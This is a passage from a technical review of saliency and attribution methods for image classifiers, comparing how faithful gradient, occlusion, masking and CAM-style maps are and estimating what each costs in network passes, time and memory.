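I think it makes sense to look through sorted examples first, then use maps to look for small or unexpected regions that could account for whatever the examples don't explain.

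### The methods side by side

The table omits the study of unknown cues because that study's conclusion concerns attribution maps as a group. "No evidence" means none of these studies tested the combination.

| Test | Gradients | Occlusion | Many-region masking | Receptive-field approach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GridPG | Near chance at the pixels | Weaker at the pixels than at later layers | RISE poor at every layer | Covering blocks of the last feature map did about as well as Grad-CAM |
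| DiFull | Almost perfect | Almost perfect | RISE noisy in about half the cases | Covering blocks of the last feature map did well, with some blur at borders |
| Partly disconnected VGG-16 | No evidence, but must be zero | No evidence, but must be zero inside the area | No evidence; Shapley values must be zero | No evidence; removal must give zero |
| FunnyBirds ranking | Integrated gradients 0.59–0.67; no evidence for plain gradients | No evidence | RISE 0.56–0.79 | BagNet 0.76; no evidence for perturbing positions |
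| Planted triggers | None consistently beat a blank map | Consistently beat a blank map | None consistently beat a blank map | No evidence |

Occlusion has the best record, but it has no result on FunnyBirds. The reference ranking in that test would have favoured it, because the ranking comes from removing one part at a time, which is occlusion with a perfect fill. The receptive-field approach has the least evidence. Its good grid results come from covering blocks of 5 by 5 positions, while ReciproCAM keeps only one position. None of the tests checked whether a method that translates positions to pixels, such as sharing ratio decomposition, places the evidence correctly.

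### How far the results carry over

A method's failures on these tests generalize to ordinary models better than its successes do. If a method highlights a region that can't affect the output, the fault is in its formula and will recur in any network where the same conditions hold. Success on DiFull is much weaker evidence. At the last layer of a ResNet, the plain gradient is the same at every position of the connected photograph and zero elsewhere, so it gets an almost perfect score without showing which part of the photograph mattered.

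FunnyBirds is easier than real photographs in some ways. Its parts have clear outlines, and the network had seen incomplete birds in training. Hesse and colleagues report that using real backgrounds and textured parts made little difference to the results. However, an ordinary classifier's evidence may not divide into five nameable parts. Planted triggers are also unusually compact and powerful, so a method that finds them may still miss a faint colour cast or a combination of weak cues.

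The results also depend on the network. On FunnyBirds, RISE had a higher overall score than gradient times input with VGG-16 and the transformer, but a slightly lower one with ResNet-50. The grid studies covered only convolutional networks. Someone who needs to trust a map for a particular convolutional classifier can run DiFull on that classifier without retraining it. To test for shortcuts, they can fine-tune one copy on images with a planted mark that predicts the label, and another on images where the mark is unrelated to the label. A useful method should highlight the mark much more strongly for the first copy.

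## Counting the cost

Checking a map takes several times as long as making it, because each check requires another map. One uses a second fill value, one uses a slightly noisy copy of the image, and one uses a network with random weights. Including the original, that makes four maps per image. For 1,000 images, this takes about a minute with a method that needs 14 milliseconds per map, and 29 hours with one that needs 26 seconds. Users can estimate the time before choosing a method, because nearly all of it is spent running the network.

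### A budget in passes

With one full forward pass as the unit, the cost of a map is

cost = n_full + h × n_head + b × n_back,

where the three n's are the numbers of full forward passes, head-only passes and backward passes. The head's share of the work in a full pass is h, and b is the cost of a backward pass. Computing the gradient for a layer's input takes about as much arithmetic as running the layer forward, so b is about 1. It rises to about 2 if the software also computes gradients for the weights, which training needs but attribution doesn't.

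The architecture determines h. Nakandala, Kumar and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Incremental and Approximate Inference for Faster Occlusion-based Deep CNN Explanations*, estimate a network's cost from its convolutions, which typically account for at least 90% of the work. A layer with C_in input channels, C_out output channels, a k by k window and an H by W output grid needs

(C_in × k²) × (C_out × H × W)

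multiplications. PyTorch's standard ResNet-50 needs about 4.1 billion in total for a 224 by 224 image. The head after the last stage needs only 2 million, because it multiplies 2,048 channel averages by the weights for 1,000 classes. That makes h about 0.0005.

The table gives the budget for one map of one class.

| Method | Full forward passes | Head-only passes | Backward passes | Access needed |
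| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | 1 | 0 | 1 | Gradients |
| Grad-CAM, last stage | 1 | 0 | 1, through the head only | Gradients and an internal layer |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 | 0 | 50 | Gradients |
| Occlusion, 32-pixel window, stride 16 | 169 | 0 | 0 | Outputs only |
| Occlusion, 32-pixel window, stride 8 | 625 | 0 | 0 | Outputs only |
| RISE | 8,000 | 0 | 0 | Outputs only |
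| Score-CAM, last stage | 2,048 | 0 | 0 | An internal layer |
| Ablation-CAM, last stage | 1 | 2,048 | 0 | An internal layer |
| ReciproCAM, last stage | 1 | 49 | 0 | An internal layer |

Occlusion and Score-CAM also need a pass or two for the unaltered or blank image. A window w pixels wide with a stride of s has ((224 − w)/s + 1)² positions, so a 32-pixel window has 169 with a stride of 16 and 625 with a stride of 8. Agarwal and Nguyen's 29-pixel window with a stride of 3 has 4,356. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used 4,000 RISE masks on VGG-16 and 8,000 on ResNet-50.

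The plain gradient takes the equivalent of about 2 full passes, integrated gradients about 100 and ReciproCAM 1.02. Ablation-CAM takes only about 2, because 2,048 runs of this tiny head add up to a single full pass. This holds only if the software keeps the feature map and reruns just the head. If it reruns the whole network for each channel, Ablation-CAM takes as much computation as Score-CAM. The number of channels matters more with a larger head. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) describes Ablation-CAM++, which removes channels in groups to reduce the number of runs.

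Occlusion needs especially large amounts of computation on large images. If each side of the image is ten times longer and the window and stride stay the same, there are 139 × 139 window positions, or 114 times as many, and each pass through a convolutional network needs about 100 times the arithmetic. Occlusion then needs over 11,000 times as much computation, while a plain gradient needs only about 100 times as much. For whole microscope slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) suggests coarser versions of RISE.

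### Access and memory

Methods that need only a classifier's outputs work through a web service, but the user pays for every pass. At $1 per 1,000 images, a map from 169 windows costs 17 cents and a RISE map costs $8. The service must also return a score for the class, because a label alone doesn't show a gradual drop.

RISE is also a useful control because it doesn't use the network's internals. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) runs it with 4,000 masks alongside methods that use gradients or internal layers. If those methods are no more faithful than RISE, their access to the internals has brought no benefit.

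A backward pass needs more memory than a forward pass because the software has to keep each layer's output until the backward pass has used it. In ResNet-50, the convolutions alone produce 11.1 million values per image, or 44 megabytes at four bytes each. Running all 50 steps of integrated gradients in one batch therefore takes at least 2.2 gigabytes. Smaller batches use less memory, and adding up the gradients batch by batch gives the same map.

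### What the clock shows

Byun and Lee timed ReciproCAM and several other methods on ResNet-50, averaging over 1,000 ImageNet photographs on an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) and *Believe The HiPe* (Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison, 2021) report timings for other sets of methods. Cooper and colleagues used a slower card, the RTX 2060, so times are directly comparable only within a column.

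| Method | Milliseconds, Byun and Lee | Milliseconds, *Fusion-CAM* | Milliseconds, Cooper and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReciproCAM | 13.8 | – | – |
| Grad-CAM | 16.0 | 28 | 30 |
| Plain gradient | – | – | 60 |
| Group-CAM (masks from groups of channels) | – | 498 | – |
| Hierarchical perturbation | – | – | 940 |
| Score-CAM | 2,039.7 | 4,036 | – |
| RISE | – | – | 25,870 |
| Extremal perturbations | – | – | 53,400 |

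Score-CAM needs about 2,000 times as many passes as ReciproCAM, but ReciproCAM was only 148 times faster. This is probably because Score-CAM can process its masked images in batches, whereas a single image leaves most of a graphics card idle. Score-CAM averaged 1.0 millisecond per pass. But the benefit of batching varies with the network and the hardware, and Nakandala and colleagues found that batching alone made occlusion less than twice as fast.

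At 1 millisecond per pass, the two occlusion settings in the budget would take about 0.2 and 0.6 seconds per image on the RTX 3090, and RISE would take 8 seconds. By these estimates, occlusion is fast enough for a handful of important images. For all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the measured times add up to 12 minutes for ReciproCAM and 28 hours for Score-CAM.

The 2.2-millisecond difference between ReciproCAM and Grad-CAM is rarely a reason to choose one over the other, because the same forward pass takes up most of the time in both. The choice depends more on whether gradients are available.

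### Why earlier layers cost more

ReciproCAM needs this little computation only when the network is split at the last stage. Splitting the network earlier gives each position a smaller receptive field, but it leaves more positions to test and more layers to rerun for each one. The table applies the multiplication formula to ResNet-50.

| Stage perturbed | Positions | Head's share of a full pass | Total cost in full passes | Memory for all masked maps together |
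| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 49 | 0.05% | 1.02 | 20 MB |
| 3 | 196 | 20% | 40 | 157 MB |
| 2 | 784 | 56% | 437 | 1.3 GB |
| 1 | 3,136 | 81% | 2,534 | 10 GB |

At stage 2, ReciproCAM needs more arithmetic than occlusion with 169 windows, and at stage 1 it needs more than Score-CAM does at the last stage. Stage 3 still requires fairly little computation, but its central positions can already depend on the whole image. Testing every position therefore requires a lot of computation at the stages where the architecture guarantees a small region.

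Keeping blocks of 2 by 2 positions at stage 2 reduces the number of passes from 437 to about 110. It also leaves the feature map slightly less empty, but the result is coarser.

### Faster occlusion with receptive fields

Ordinary occlusion repeats a lot of work because most of the image stays the same when the patch moves. Nakandala and colleagues cite an earlier study that needed 500,000 passes for one image, which took an hour on a graphics card. Their tool, Krypton, runs the network once on the original image and saves every layer's output. For each position of the patch, it recomputes only the part of each layer's output that the patch can affect and reuses the saved values for the rest.

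This is receptive-field arithmetic in the opposite direction. A position needs recomputing only if its receptive field overlaps the patch. If the changed area is W_in positions wide before a layer with window width k and stride s, its width after the layer is

W_out = (W_in + k − 1)/s, rounded up,

with the width of the grid as the maximum. For example, a 16-pixel patch becomes 18 positions wide after a 3 by 3 convolution with a stride of 1, and 20 after a second one. A 2 by 2 pooling layer with a stride of 2 then reduces the width to 11, but it also halves the width of the grid.

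The next table follows a 16-pixel patch in the middle of the image through VGG-16, whose convolutions form five blocks separated by pooling layers. The last two columns give the number of multiplications in billions.

| Block | Width of grid | Width of changed area at end of block | Share of grid changed | Full cost | Recomputed cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 224 | 20 | 0.8% | 1.94 | 0.02 |
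| 2 | 112 | 15 | 1.8% | 2.77 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 56 | 14 | 6% | 4.62 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 28 | 14 | 25% | 4.62 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 14 | 14 | 100% | 1.39 | 1.04 |

The changed area stays about 14 positions wide from the third block onwards, but the grid shrinks until the area fills it, so almost all the saving comes from the early blocks. The total falls from 15.3 billion multiplications to 2.2 billion, a factor of 6.8. A patch in a corner would save more, because part of the area it could affect lies outside the grid.

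The same calculation for ResNet-50 gives a factor of only about 2.1. Its receptive fields grow faster, and the changed area fills the grid by the fourth of the six blocks in stage 3, so all the work after that point has to be repeated for every patch. In a standard vision transformer, a single attention layer can spread the change to every token, so this exact method would save almost no computation.

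Nakandala and colleagues measured Krypton's actual speedups over ordinary batched occlusion on retinal scans, chest X-rays and ImageNet photographs, using a 16-pixel patch and a stride of 4. The speedup from Krypton's exact method was the same for every dataset, while the speedup from its approximate method varied.

| Network | Exact, ordinary processor | Exact, graphics card | Approximate, ordinary processor | Approximate, graphics card |
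| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 13.8–34.5 | 8.6–16.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 4.9–14.8 | 3.1–6.2 |
| Inception v3 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 3.7–8.0 | 2.3–4.5 |

Krypton's exact version was slower than ordinary occlusion for Inception v3 on a graphics card. Cutting out and copying many small pieces of a layer takes time that the multiplication count doesn't include, and Inception's branching design makes this worse. An early version of Krypton was slower on graphics cards in general, until the researchers wrote code to copy the pieces in parallel. Krypton reduced peak memory on the graphics card by up to 58%, because it stores one copy of the unchanged layers for the whole batch.

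### What the approximate version gives up

One of the two shortcuts that Krypton's approximate mode adds is to limit the changed area to a chosen fraction of the grid's width. This omits the positions at the edge of the area, which the patch usually affects least because few paths connect it to them.

The second shortcut maps the image with a large stride S₁, then returns with the normal stride S₂ to the fraction r of the image where the output fell most. It reduces the number of passes by a factor of

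S₁²/(S₂² + r S₁²).

With strides of 16 and 4 and r = 0.25, the factor is 256/(16 + 64) = 3.2. It cannot exceed 1/r, however large the first stride is, because the second stage still processes a fraction r of the image at the smaller stride.

The 34.5-fold gain came from VGG-16 on retinal scans, where the researchers set r to 0.1 because they expected small regions of interest. They tuned the first shortcut, without the second, to keep the SSIM similarity between exact and approximate maps near 0.9, where 1 means identical. *Incremental and Approximate Computations for Accelerating Deep CNN Inference*, a longer account of the tool by Nakandala, Nagrecha and colleagues, reports a similarity of only about 0.6 for an example retinal scan with both shortcuts at these settings.

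Some of that loss is harmless because the shortcut is designed to leave unimportant areas coarse. It is still safer to use the approximate map to find candidate regions, then occlude those regions and run the full network each time. The longer account also extends Krypton from three specific networks to any convolutional network in PyTorch.

### Searching from coarse to fine

Hierarchical perturbation, which Cooper and colleagues call HiPe, also uses most of its passes on regions that affect the output, but it needs only the classifier's outputs. It fills each large, overlapping square with that square's average colour and adds each drop in the output to the map. It then divides a region into smaller squares only if the region's highest score is at least halfway between the map's lowest and highest values.

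For a 224 by 224 image, the published rules allow up to three rounds, with squares 56, 28 and 14 pixels wide. Testing every square would take 49 + 225 + 961 = 1,235 passes. If a quarter of the squares qualify in the second and third rounds, the total is about 345. The measured 0.94 seconds is about as long as RISE takes for 290 passes on the same card, so a typical image seems to need far fewer than 1,235.

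HiPe was 27 times faster than RISE, and its maps were about as good on the COCO photographs. The highest-scoring point fell on the right object 54.6% of the time for HiPe and 55.6% for RISE. HiPe had the better insertion score (0.68 against 0.65) but the worse deletion score (0.43 against 0.40, where lower is better).

However, HiPe covers one area at a time, so like occlusion it can miss redundant evidence, which also makes it slow. If no square in the first round lowers the output, all scores are zero, so every region meets the halfway rule, and HiPe can run all 1,235 passes and still produce a blank map.

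### Training an explainer once

A trained explainer requires nearly all its computation up front, during training. In *What You See is What You Classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) train a second network that takes an image and produces a mask for every class in a single pass. They use DeepLabV3, a network designed to outline objects, but train it from scratch so that it has not already learned to outline them.

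The classifier's weights stay fixed while the explainer trains. The classifier receives each image twice, once with only the masked-in area visible and once with only the rest. The training objective favors correct classes for the first version, maximum uncertainty for the second, and small, smooth masks. Stalder and colleagues explain that this requires the classifier's training images and labels, as well as backward passes through the classifier. Once trained, the explainer can produce masks without the classifier.

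Whether training an explainer saves compute depends on the number of images to explain. Suppose training uses 10,000 images 30 times each, and one pass of the explainer takes as much compute as eight passes of the classifier. Each use of an image then takes 2 forward and 2 backward passes of the classifier, plus the equivalent of 3 × 8 = 24 passes for the explainer, whose training also needs weight gradients. The total is 300,000 × 28 = 8.4 million passes. Each new map takes the equivalent of 8 more, so the explainer uses less compute overall than RISE after about 1,050 images, and less than occlusion with 169 windows after about 52,000. It never uses less than ReciproCAM or Grad-CAM.

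This estimate leaves out failed attempts and the search for good settings. Cooper and colleagues point out that every new classifier or dataset requires new training, which roughly doubles the work of choosing an architecture and settings.

The explainer's masks can be very specific to a class. On photographs containing cats, VGG-16 gave "cat" an average probability of 61% when only the area inside the explainer's cat mask was visible, and 6% when only the area inside its dog mask was. With RISE, the figures were 50% and 42%. This comparison favours the explainer, because Stalder and colleagues trained it to produce masks that keep the right class recognisable, whereas RISE masks usually cover more of the image.

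Training the explainer also worked less well for some classifiers. For ResNet-50 on COCO, its masks agreed with the true object outlines on 65.3% of pixels, compared with 67.3% for Grad-CAM and 70.4% for an empty mask. Outlines are a weak test of faithfulness, but Stalder and colleagues also report that this combination was harder to train.

The more serious risk, as with AHA, is that the explainer highlights the region that usually matters for the class even when the classifier used something else. Running the classifier on the masked image and on its complement reveals many of these errors and takes only two extra passes.
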